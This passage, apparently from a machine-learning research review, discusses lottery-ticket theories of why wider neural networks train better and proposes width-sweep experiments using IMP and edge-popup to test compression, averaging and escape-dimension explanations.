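Large $m$ is a serious obstacle even in small networks. A unit in Lenet's first hidden layer has 784 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. Preserving just the averages, squares and products of these weights could take up to 392,055 units, but the layer has only 300. Wang and colleagues hope that real networks vary in far fewer directions than this. In their network experiment, which has only two inputs, they compressed a one-hidden-layer network from 10,000 units to 1,000 before training. The compressed network's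 loss stayed almost identical to the original's under several training methods.

### Predictions for width sweeps

The strong-ticket bounds concern untrained subnetworks, so sweeps that use IMP cannot test them, but a sweep with edge-popup could. For each random network, researchers would find the largest trained network that its best untrained subnetwork can match, then check whether the size of that trained network grows in proportion to the number of random weights. A shortfall would be hard to interpret because edge-popup may have missed a better subnetwork.

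The more-tickets conjecture makes a clearer prediction for IMP. Wider networks should more often contain good tickets at step 0, so the original weights should become more useful as width increases. In the widened ResNet-20s, tickets reset to step 0 kept only a small lead over the same masks with new weights. This counts against the conjecture, although masks from the standard loop might give a different result.

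If averaging explains the benefit of width, removing half of a network's independent tickets should roughly double its squared error. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenfeld and colleagues' curves, where error at first stays low as weights are pruned, unless pruning starts by removing duplicate tickets or weights that contribute to no ticket. Those curves measure classification error, not squared error, so a fair test would prune networks trained on a task like Liu and Tegmark's.

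Compression theory predicts that the smallest equivalent network grows very slowly with width when $m$ is fixed. Lenet's nearly constant ticket size resembles this prediction, but widening both of its hidden layers also changes $m$, and IMP does not compress by merging units. A sweep of one-hidden-layer networks with two or three inputs would meet the theory's conditions and take very little compute.

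The idea of escape dimensions predicts fewer failed runs as dense networks widen, but it makes no definite prediction about how large a ticket will be or how much it will outperform a random mask. It also doesn't clearly explain why spreading a fixed number of weights over more units should help, as it did in Golubeva and colleagues' networks. Counting failed runs for dense networks, tickets and random masks at each width would show whether a wide network stays easy to train after pruning.
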